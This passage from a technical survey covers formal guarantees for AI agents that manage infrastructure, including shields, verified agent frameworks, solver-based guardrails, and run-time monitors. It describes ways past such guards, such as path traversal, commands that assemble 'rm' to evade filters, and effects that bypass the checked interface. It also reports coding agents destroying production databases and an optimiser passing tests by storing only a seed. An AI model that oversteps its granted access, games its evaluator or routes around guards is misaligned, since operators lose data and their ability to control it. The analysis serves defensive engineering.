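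ProbGuard has the same weakness, because it learns its probabilities before deployment and doesn't update them while the agent runs. An attacker can cause a much larger shift by finding an input that makes the agent fail and using it every time.

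## Can a guarantee hold whatever the agent does?

An agent's failure rate in tests no longer matters once an attacker can make it fail at will. The guard in the three-replica service would still work, because the proof behind it doesn't depend on how the agent decides. Under that proof, the guarded system stays safe whatever action the agent chooses at any moment.

### A proof without the agent in it

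Let *P* be the invariant, and let *G*(*s*, *a*) mean that the guard lets action *a* through in state *s*. The guard can't block crashes or steps by other programs, so *G* is always true for those. The proof has to establish two conditions:

for all *s* in *I*: *P*(*s*)

for all (*s*, *a*, *s*′) in *T*: *P*(*s*) ∧ *G*(*s*, *a*) ⇒ *P*(*s*′)

These are the two checks for an inductive invariant, with the guard added to the second. If replicas don't crash, the three-replica service passes both, whichever of its nine commands (three stops and six starts) the agent picks.

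Neither condition involves the model's weights, so retraining can't break the proof. Retraining did break the proof about the tiny replica network, when −0.6 became −0.4. The bound also holds if the company switches to another provider's model or an attacker takes over the agent completely.

If someone adds "delete the service" to the nine commands, the second condition fails unless the guard blocks the new command. A team that relies on such a proof therefore has to review every new tool it gives the agent, but not every new model.

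### Computing a shield

If replicas can crash, the guard has to block more actions. Suppose any running replica can crash at any moment, but a second one never crashes until the first is running again. The earlier guard lets the agent stop a replica while three are running. That leaves two, and a crash can then leave only one, which is unsafe. The guard therefore has to block the stop, even though the stop itself leads to a safe state.

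A *shield* is a guard that allows only actions after which the system can still be kept safe, whatever the environment does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes one by treating the problem as a game between the agent's side and its environment. The environment wins if it forces the system into an unsafe state.

The computation works backwards from the unsafe states. Let *W*₀ be the set of all safe states. *W*ᵢ₊₁ contains the states of *W*ᵢ from which every possible crash leads to another state in *W*ᵢ. This step repeats until it removes no states, and the remaining set, *W*, is the safe region. Checking crashes is enough here because the agent can always wait without doing harm. Where waiting can be dangerous, a state stays only if the agent can also respond safely to everything the environment might do.

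For the replicas, only two numbers matter, how many the agent has stopped and how many have crashed:

| Stopped by the agent | Crashed | Three replicas | Four replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 running, stays | 4 running, stays |
| 0 | 1 | 2 running, stays | 3 running, stays |
| 1 | 0 | 2 running, removed because a crash leaves 1 | 3 running, stays |
| 1 | 1 | 1 running, unsafe | 2 running, stays |
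| 2 | 0 | 1 running, unsafe | 2 running, removed because a crash leaves 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 running, unsafe | 1 running, unsafe |

With three replicas, stopping any of them takes the system out of the safe region, so the shield blocks every stop. The agent can upgrade a replica only after it crashes, by starting it again in the new version. If none crashes, all three stay on the old version forever.

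With four replicas, the agent may stop one whenever it has no other replica stopped, so it can upgrade them one at a time. In general, if at least *m* replicas must run and up to *k* can be down after crashes, the agent needs at least *m* + *k* + 1 replicas to stop one deliberately. Here *m* is 2 and *k* is 1, so it needs four.

The guarantee therefore requires a third more machines, and a cleverer guard couldn't reduce that number. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible: a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the assumptions. A company that won't pay for a fourth replica has to accept a weaker specification or assume that nothing crashes during an upgrade.

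Some shields have to account for what can happen several steps later. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 94 litres, up to 6 litres can flow in before it may close again, which could bring the level to 100. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93 litres. The algorithm computed this limit by searching a game with 602 states.

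A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and replace an unsafe one. Checking afterwards works even if the agent has no information about the shield. The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield selects the first safe one.

The proof depends on assumptions about the environment. If two replicas crash together, which the model rules out, the guarantee no longer applies from then on. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the same game for environments whose inner workings the designer doesn't know, where much of the difficulty is finding the right assumptions.

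### A deadline and a fallback program

No shield can guarantee that an arbitrary agent finishes the upgrade, because it may do nothing. With four replicas, every state in the region has a path to the finished upgrade, but nothing forces the agent to take it.

An engineer can restore the guarantee by not relying on the agent to finish. Suppose the agent has 30 minutes. After that, the guard refuses its commands, and a conventional, verified program takes over behind the same shield. This fallback program stops only replicas running the old version, and it restarts stopped or crashed replicas only in the new version.

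The ranking argument for the three-replica upgrade also applies with four replicas. The total score is at most 8, and the shield always leaves the fallback a step that lowers it, so the fallback needs at most eight steps, plus one for each new replica that crashes along the way. Each step takes at most two minutes, so if no new replica crashes, the upgrade finishes within 30 + 16 = 46 minutes, even if the agent spent its half hour undoing its own work.

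This argument needs several assumptions:

- The fallback can finish from every state in which the agent might leave the system. If the agent could also delete the new version's program files, the shield would have to block that too.
- The deadline also stops commands that are already on their way. A late stop would still have to pass the shield, so it couldn't make the service unsafe, but it could undo a step of the fallback's work.
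- The fallback keeps running, and every start succeeds in time. If the new version can't start at all, the specification has to accept another ending, such as a return to the old version.

Controllers verified with Anvil would suit this role, because their proofs cover half-finished changes left by a crash. No fallback would help with only three replicas, because the shield would block its stop commands too.

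If the fallback can do the whole of a routine upgrade, an engineer might well ask why the agent is needed. An agent is more useful for a failure that nobody anticipated, but no one has written a program that is sure to repair such a failure. In that case, the fallback can at most guarantee that the system ends in some known, acceptable state, and the repair itself depends on the agent.

### Containment Verification

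*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the idea of an unrestricted agent to an agent framework, the conventional software that receives a model's output and carries out the actions. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It represents the model as a procedure with no body that returns some value of the type "action". The code specifies nothing else about the model, so the proof has to hold for every value of that type.

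The proof connects two models of the framework. The abstract one contains only what the safety rules need, and the detailed one describes how the framework operates. The theorem has two conditions:

1. In the abstract model, every step obeys the rules, whatever actions arrive.
2. The two models start in matching states, and every detailed step matches an abstract step with the same action. If the abstract step obeys the rules, so does the detailed one.

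Every step of the detailed model therefore obeys the rules, whatever chooses the actions. For any run of the detailed model, the second condition guarantees an abstract run with the same actions that matches it step by step. Each abstract step obeys the rules by the first condition, and the second condition then implies that the matching detailed step obeys them too.

In the replica service, the abstract model could record only the number of running replicas, while the detailed model also records which replicas are running and the version of each. Stopping replica two in the detailed model then matches a step in the abstract model that lowers the count from three to two. If the guard blocks the stop, the matching abstract step leaves the count unchanged.

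Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a very small framework in which an agent is a graph of connected tasks. A loop reads each action and moves to the next task. The interface has four types of action. The rules let the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, call only tools on a list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. The step limit ensures that every run ends, though the agent may not have finished its work.

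A pipeline of language models wrote the specification, models and proofs for two example agents in four runs, each using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny checked each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and then translated the verified code into Python. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework. They have not yet shown that the method scales to interfaces with dozens of action types.

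The theorem covers the agent's real effects only if all of them pass through the verified interface, an assumption called effect exclusivity. If the agent can open a file without going through that interface, the proof does not cover that file.

The rules also have to match what their writer meant. In the printed theorem, a path is inside the workspace if it "starts with" the workspace's path. If that check only compares text and nothing resolves the path first, /work/../secrets passes for a workspace at /work, even though the two dots lead out of the folder.

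### A verified rule that constrains nothing

Because language models wrote the specifications, Moon and Varshney added three automatic checks. The code must be well formed, the proof must fail when its main invariant is removed, and it must also fail when an error is planted in it. One of these checks should catch a specification so weak that anything satisfies it.

The pipeline also hid the framework's code from the model while it wrote the safety property, so that the model couldn't just describe what the code already did. For comparison, the team ran the pipeline with the code visible.

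One of the two agents answered questions by reading documents from an approved list. The template for the safety property had no field for documents, only a list of tool calls and a list of allowed tools. When the model had no access to the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule "every tool call is on the allowed list" restricted which documents the agent could read. When it had access, it left the list of tool calls empty because documents aren't tools, so the rule held whatever the agent read.

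Every item on an empty list is allowed, so Dafny proved the rule and the specification passed all three checks, even though it put no restriction on the documents. The checks tested the main invariant, which was sound, but not whether each safety rule applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list can be non-empty in some reachable state. For the replica service, the equivalent check would confirm that the agent can reach a state in which the guard has a stop to evaluate.

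### Proofs in advance and checks at run time

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, run a solver while the agent works. The agent has to submit each action in a fixed format, which a conventional program translates into logic. Z3 then looks for a solution to

*s* ∧ *j* ∧ Φ

where *s* describes the current state, *j* the effect of the action and Φ the safety rules. If there is no solution, the guardrail blocks the action.

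By their theorem, every state the agent reaches satisfies Φ, because the starting state satisfies it, a blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and an action that passes the check leads to a state consistent with the rules. The theorem assumes that the translation is faithful, that the agent can't alter the rules, and that every action goes through the check.

A solution shows only that at least one outcome of the action obeys the rules. That is enough in their model, where each action has exactly one outcome, but if a stop could also be followed by a crash, Z3 could find the outcome without the crash and the guardrail would allow the stop. The guardrail would have to search for an outcome that breaks the rules, as in the firewall example, and allow the action only if none exists. It would also have to check more than one step ahead, because an action such as opening the water valve at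 94 litres is harmless for the first two seconds. Replacing Φ with the shield's region *W* would solve this, but someone has to compute *W* first.

Because the state includes the agent's history, the guardrail can catch a forbidden act that the agent splits into harmless-looking parts. In one test, the agent could transfer at most 500 in total. Two transfers of 300 are each within the limit, but the second would bring the total to 600, so the solver rejects it. A conventional access check that looked at each transfer alone let such payments through.

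In another test, an agent read confidential data on an internal network, after which the rules barred it from switching to the public internet. It tried for several more rounds and then gave up. The solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds per decision. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, not as a statistical measure of security. They acknowledge that if someone leaves out a rule, the agent can exploit the gap and still pass every check.

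Access policies can do part of the same job. Cedar is an open-source AWS language for writing them. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar's "permit" and "forbid" rules combine the same way as the "allow" and "deny" statements in AWS's own access policies. Cedar's engine decides each request separately, so for the split transfers, the application would have to supply the running total with every request.

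If evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. This is risky for a "forbid" rule. Suppose a rule forbids deleting any database labeled as production, and one database has no label. The rule may fail with an error instead of blocking the deletion, and a broad "permit" rule would then allow it. Cedar's validator reduces this risk when someone writes the rules. It checks that everything a rule refers to fits the application's declared types of users, resources and actions (*AutoCedar*, 2026).

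Engineers can also prove facts about a set of Cedar rules before using it, for example that a rewritten version grants exactly the same permissions. Zelkova sometimes returns "unknown", but Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough that its translation into logic is decidable, so a solver can in principle always reach an answer. *Cedar* (2024) reports that they also proved important properties of the design in Lean, a proof assistant, but the engine that makes the decisions is a separate program written in Rust.

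*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language for run-time rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In one example, the agent must ask the user before transferring money to anyone who isn't a verified family member. The language has a formal definition, but the evidence that it keeps agents safe comes from experiments.

In those experiments, AgentSpec's rules caught over 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. They also stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task, while its success on safe tasks fell only slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. However, the team had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that appeared in the tests.

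AgentSpec's possible responses include stopping the agent and asking the model to reconsider. Of these two, only stopping the agent can support a guarantee that holds for every agent, because a model asked to reconsider still makes the decision.

| | What a proof covers | What happens at run time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment Verification | every action sequence in the modelled framework | the verified loop accepts or rejects each action | an effect bypasses the loop, or a rule constrains nothing |
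| Provably Secure Agent Guardrail | every state reached through checked actions | Z3 checks each action | a wrong translation or a missing rule |
| Cedar | the language's design and, if an engineer asks, a particular set of rules | the engine decides each request | a missing rule, or an error that disables a "forbid" rule |
| AgentSpec | none for the agent's safety in general; tests supply the evidence | matching rules intervene | a condition misses a dangerous action |

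*VeriGuard* (2025) belongs to the same family. Moon and Varshney describe it as verifying generated code that enforces an agent's rules, a different target from the framework that carries out the actions. Dantas and colleagues conclude in their review that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

### When one of the actions is a shell

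Many agents that manage infrastructure have a command shell, which runs any command the agent types. A proof about such an agent has to include an action "run *c*", where *c* can be any text. A guarantee that covers every action must therefore cover commands that delete the database, switch off the guard, or search the disk for a token and send it to a cloud provider.

The proof may still hold but guarantee almost nothing. If an engineer adds the shell to PocketFlow's list of allowed tools, the theorem that the agent calls only allowed tools remains true, because the shell is now one of them. But the rule about files no longer protects anything, since a shell command can read a file outside the workspace without the framework registering a read. Moon and Varshney write that such a tool "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the agent is limited only by what the shell can't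 do.

Checking the text of each command is a poor remedy. AgentSpec gives rm, which deletes files, as an example of a dangerous command, but there are many other ways to delete a file from a shell, such as overwriting it or running a script that assembles the word "rm" from pieces. No program can determine for every possible script whether it will eventually delete something, so a filter has to block some harmless commands or miss some harmful ones.

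An engineer who needs both a shell and a guarantee can put the guard on the cluster's server. Whatever the agent types, a request to stop a replica arrives there as a specific operation on a specific object. The guard therefore has to handle only a few types of request, so a proof over all actions is possible again. PocketOS's agent used a single deletion command that Railway's server could have refused or delayed. The guarantee holds only if the agent can't reach the replicas another way, such as by logging in to the machines they run on.

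### Narrow interfaces or isolation

Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, tested how much the interface matters. They built an emulated network of about 25 nodes that already carried many customers' services, and had an agent change it through different interfaces, keeping the model, prompt and step limit the same. After each run, a separate program checked whether the agent had done its task and whether it had damaged anyone else's service.

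In the hardest task, the agent had to add two sites to a customer's network, move two and remove one. It failed in all six runs when it used a raw shell, usually with about 85% of the connections in place. It succeeded in all six when it used a narrow interface, where it described the service it wanted and a conventional program made the changes as one transaction. If the two interfaces were equally good, the chance of all six pairs of runs differing in the same direction would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. The agent took 3 steps with the narrow interface and 40 with the shell, but 40 was the limit, so the shell runs might have gone on longer.

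This is good evidence that the narrow interface made the agent more reliable, but it doesn't show which part helped, because the typed requests, the transactions and the engineering behind them all changed together.

However, the agent never damaged another customer's service, whichever interface it used, even when the team injected faults such as lost packets. Adding a list of forbidden commands to one of the intermediate interfaces made no difference because there was no damage to prevent. Bracciale and colleagues credit the network's isolation, which keeps each customer's routes in a separate table. They add that agents in difficulty gave up instead of breaking things.

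Isolation is a plausible explanation, but the experiment never removed isolation, so its results can't separate that effect from this model's caution. The raw shell caused no damage, but there were only 30 runs across the three set-ups, so the true damage rate could still be as high as about 10%.

Isolation limits what every possible agent can do only if the agent has no command that can change the isolation. Separate tables keep one customer's mistakes from affecting another's traffic, but an agent with an unrestricted shell may still be able to delete the tables. The benchmark checks that they are intact after every run, presumably because some commands could damage them.

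## Does the proof describe the system that is running?

A proof that isolation protects every customer stays valid even if the agent turns out to have a command that deletes the routing tables. It just doesn't describe that network. A valid proof can fail to protect a live system in four ways:

- The agent causes an effect that the model leaves out.
- The specification misses something that people care about.
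- The system changes after the engineer has modelled it.
- The verifier, or some code that the proof takes on trust, contains an error.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Developers and agents often revise a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements, using a model of the environment. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps in this process. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements and what people want. The model gap is the difference between the model and the real world. Tests leave an evaluation gap when they miss cases in the model. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but doesn't affect the other two.

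In one of their examples, an AI optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name. The benchmark generated its values from a seed, a number from which a program can recompute the whole sequence. The optimised store kept only the seed and recomputed the values on request. It ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it would have lost real customers' data. The requirements didn't include keeping whatever a client stores, and the model contained only predictable values. Someone could also have proved the program correct using the same requirements and model.

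Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. Whether a model omits something important depends on things outside the model, so reasoning within it can't settle the question. A more detailed model may have omissions of its own. Testing on the live system avoids this problem, but large outages and security breaches are too risky to try there, and some conditions arise only later. People also can't list everything they want in advance. For example, a company may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out a four-figure one.

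The argument is convincing for live infrastructure, but Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. A model of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs, and one equation can express the requirement. This closes both gaps for that property, though not for the circuit's speed or power use. The firewall formula comes close because it covers every address and port, but an engineer still has to assume the real firewall applies its rules as the formula does.

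### A comparison that deleted 22 tables

Prisma is a tool that manages the structure of a database. Its command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of that structure, but running it can delete data. If one version is a folder of past changes, Prisma has to replay those changes in a scratch database, called the shadow database. If the user supplies the shadow database, Prisma empties it first. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns against using the real database's address for the shadow database, because that "might delete all the data in your database".

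*Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026), dated 28 July, describes a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 that was repairing the structure of a personal project's database. The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. A Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), adds that the folder of past changes was out of date. Two tables were missing from it, so Prisma didn't recreate them when it rebuilt the structure. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

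The only source for the story is one developer's post on Reddit. The mechanism is better established, because Prisma documents it. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, another user reports losing a production database to the same mistake and doesn't mention an agent. Antipov writes that Claude mistook the production database for a temporary one, but the command shows only that the agent put the wrong address in that field.

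An engineer could easily model "compare" as an action that changes nothing. In that model, "no action deletes production data" might be provable, although the real command can delete all of it. A correct model would include the transition "compare, using *x* as the shadow database, empties *x*". The specification would then fail unless a guard checked that *x* held no production data.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

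The model can also be wrong about what the agent has permission to do. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS system went down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon disputes the explanation. In a statement, it attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The statement calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length or address the reported decision to delete the environment. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false".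 A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The mismatch was in Kiro's permissions, and neither account suggests that it was working on the wrong system. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper also reported that the engineer hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

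If the engineer's role allowed the deletion, the system could reach a state in which the environment was deleted, no matter who was to blame. A proof based on the permissions the engineer was supposed to have would have missed that state. Amazon's argument that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem fits this view.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

The best evidence on how verified systems fail comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three had machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it with disturbed networks and file systems, the team found 16 bugs:

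| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification doesn't require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the operating system interrupts IronFleet's verifier with a signal, it can accept an incorrect program |
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the proven part and the operating system or network | 11 | Verdi's server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |

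The IronFleet case shows how a specification can leave out something people care about. If a client sends "add one" to a counter and the network delivers the packet twice, the counter could go up by two without violating the specification. If the request were "add one replica", the service could end up with one replica too many.

Verdi's server reads incoming data with the system call recv. Its shim treated the result of each call as a whole request, but a request can arrive in several parts, and the server crashed when it tried to decode the first part alone. In another Verdi bug, a client could hide a second command in a request by including a line break. The server then sent an extra reply, and each later read returned the answer to the one before. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated update could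 overwrite a newer value with an older one.

None of the 16 bugs was in the distributed protocols, although the team spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They also analysed known bugs in mature unverified systems and found many at the protocol level. This is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered. But three prototypes are a small sample, and the team concentrated on the systems' code and specifications, so they may have missed problems in the operating system or the hardware.

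*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes the same pattern in a compiler. CompCert translates C code into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. All the reported bugs were in its specification or in parts that are trusted but not verified, and most were in the last stage, which prints the instructions.

### Configuration drift

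A proof can also stop applying even if nobody changes the verified code. The shield for four replicas assumes that after one replica crashes, no other crashes until the first is running again. Suppose each replica has its own machine when the engineer writes the proof, but maintenance later moves two of them onto one machine. The agent stops a replica on another machine, which the shield allows because all four are running. If the shared machine then fails, both its replicas crash at once and only one replica is left.

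*Configuration drift* occurs when a live system no longer matches its written configuration. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes: bugs that create resources with missing settings, automatic updates, and emergency fixes that engineers make by hand without updating the configuration files.

A model can also fail to match the running system because someone has forgotten to include part of that system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev had an agent set up a new website with Terraform. Terraform keeps a state file that describes the existing set-up, but Grigorev had forgotten to upload it. Without a record of his other site, DataTalks.Club, the agent began creating duplicates of resources he already had. He stopped it and uploaded the file, expecting the agent to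 continue removing the duplicates. Instead, it ran Terraform's destroy command. Because the file included DataTalks.Club, this wiped both sites, including a database with two and a half years of records and its snapshots. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

While the state file was missing, the model didn't contain DataTalks.Club's database, so a check that the plan deletes no database could have passed even if the plan deleted that one. Once the file was back, the same check would have rejected the destroy command.

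Finding drift requires reading the live system, and the reading can be wrong too. An empty log may mean that nothing happened or that the tool that reads the log is broken. RIVA, a system of two agents, tries to handle this by cross-checking. One agent decides which property to verify, and the other runs commands to test it. RIVA reaches a conclusion about a property only after testing it with *K* different tools. For example, with *K* = 2, it might check that a machine is reachable by pinging it and by sending it a message.

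Abuzakuk and colleagues compared RIVA with a single agent on AIOpsLab, using the model gpt-oss:120b for both. In some runs, they made a tool for reading logs or metrics return an empty answer without reporting an error. Average accuracy was:

| | All tools working | One tool returning nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| RIVA, *K* = 2 | 43.8% | 50.0% |

RIVA outscored the single agent both with and without a broken tool. The averages are odd, though, because RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than without one, and the single agent hardly got worse. The two columns may cover different mixes of tasks, or the differences may be partly chance. The results for locating a fault are easier to interpret. A broken log tool cut the single agent's accuracy from 22.2% to 11.1%, while RIVA reached 20.0% with the same broken tool.

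RIVA also had an advantage when all the tools worked, but Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of that to dividing the work between two agents, not to cross-checking. The tasks were to detect, locate and explain injected faults, so they test drift detection only indirectly. Even in the condition where it did better, RIVA was wrong half the time, which is far too often for a proof to rely on its reading of the system. Using two tools also helps only if they fail independently. If both read the same outdated copy of the cluster's state, they will agree on a wrong answer.

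### Models and specifications written by language models

Writing a model by hand takes skill and time, so engineers may want to have a language model do it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems in plain English. Each problem gives the starting conditions, the rules for each action, a goal and a plan, and the task is to decide whether the plan is valid.

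A language model translated each plan into states and transitions, and the goal into a formula of the form "eventually, the goal is true". The model checker NuSMV then decided whether the formula held. For comparison, the team simply asked the same language models whether each plan was valid:

| | Accuracy | No verdict | Share of approved plans that were invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and model checking | 95.89% | 6.87% | 0.56% |
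| GPT-5, asked directly | 99.59% | 0% | 0.35% |
| GPT-4o, translation and model checking | 52.06% | 34.61% | 40.81% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 80.37% | 0% | 3.00% |

"No verdict" means that errors in the translation prevented the check. The accuracy figures exclude plans with no verdict. If these plans count as failures, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking falls to 89.3%.

Adding a model checker made the results worse on every measure. GPT-5 could usually judge the plans when asked directly, so the likely cause is mistakes in translating them. With GPT-5, most of these mistakes caused valid plans to be rejected, which is inconvenient but safe. But Ramani and colleagues also found translations that passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan.

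One argument for formal verification is that a language model's own judgement comes with no guarantee. But here the guarantee covers only the translated plan. Suppose a service has three replicas, and an agent plans to stop replicas one and two and then start both in the new version. The translator instead writes the more usual order, in which replica one is stopped and restarted before replica two is stopped. NuSMV correctly proves that the translated plan always keeps at least two replicas running. The agent then carries out its original plan, which leaves only one running. NuSMV can't detect the error because it never receives the original plan.

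Even with a perfect translation, a goal formula alone does not rule out an upgrade that takes the whole service offline along the way, because it constrains only the final state.

Newer language models probably translate better than GPT-5, but it is safest not to use a language model for the translation. A conventional program can build the formal model from the same file or typed commands that the system will execute, as Zelkova does with access policies. If a language model writes the formal model, an engineer can test it by removing the guard and confirming that the checker finds the two-step path to a state with one replica running. If the checker still finds no violation, the formal model or the property is wrong.

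People make these mistakes as well. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined code with existing proofs and found errors in the specifications, some of which had survived for years. In some cases, the program could never reach the check, so the check could never fail and, like the empty list in Containment Verification, ruled out nothing. The remedy was to test automatically whether the program can reach each final check.

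### Which assumptions can be monitored?

A proof can be useful without covering everything. According to *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009), a proof doesn't make a system secure, but any attack on the system has to contradict at least one of the proof's hypotheses. The proof therefore gives engineers a list of assumptions to examine, where they might otherwise have only a vague feeling that the system is safe. For example, *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) states that its compiler proof relies on a sound theorem prover, a processor that follows its official specification, and a correct linker (the program that joins pieces of compiled code).

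Fonseca and colleagues' results support this defence. The faulty specifications, shims and tools usually came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the code the proofs relied on. The tests the team built for those parts can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Tests before deployment can't show whether an assumption will still hold next month, so some assumptions need a monitor, a program that checks them while the system runs. If an assumption is a safety property, a monitor can detect a violation, provided the relevant events are visible. No monitor can refute a liveness property such as "faults eventually stop". An engineer can replace such a property with a deadline, such as "the cluster goes ten minutes without a fault within the next hour", which a monitor can check.

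| Assumption | Can a program check it on the live system? |
|---|---|
| Each replica has its own machine | yes, before every stop |
| The agent is connected to the test database | yes, if each database has its own identifier |
| The agent's role can't delete storage | yes, but this doesn't cover other credentials the agent may find, as at PocketOS |
| Every change goes through the guard | partly, by comparing the server's log with the guard's, which reveals a bypass afterwards |
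| Two replicas never crash together | only a violation, once both are down |
| Faults eventually stop | no, unless a deadline replaces it |
| The verifier is sound | no, though a second verifier can recheck the proof |
| The specification covers everything people care about | no |

A useful monitor raises the alarm before harm occurs. If two replicas are on the same machine, the service is still running normally, so the shield can block further stops until someone separates them. An alarm about two simultaneous crashes comes too late to keep the service safe. To get an early warning, an engineer has to look for causes that two crashes could share, such as a machine, a power supply or a faulty update. Even an early check can be out of date by the time the agent acts, as the Enactor's was in the DynamoDB outage.

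Krentsel and colleagues recommend a monitor for each important assumption that a program can observe, with a response chosen in advance, such as halting the change or switching to a fallback. They also warn that monitors based on the original requirements and model may have the same omissions. For example, a team that didn't realise replicas might share a machine won't have written a monitor for it. So they want operators to review the monitors and add independent measurements.

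As of version 8, Prisma checks some assumptions before it changes a database. Each database carries a marker that records the version of its structure, and each migration (a scripted change to the structure) specifies the version it starts from. If the two don't match, Prisma refuses to run the migration. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the company's own blog, claims that this stops a migration aimed at the wrong database. As he describes it, though, the marker identifies only the version, so if the test and production databases have the same version, a migration meant for one could still run on the other. Version 8 also removes the shadow database, so an agent can no longer repeat the July mistake. Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the production credentials from connecting directly and running any command.
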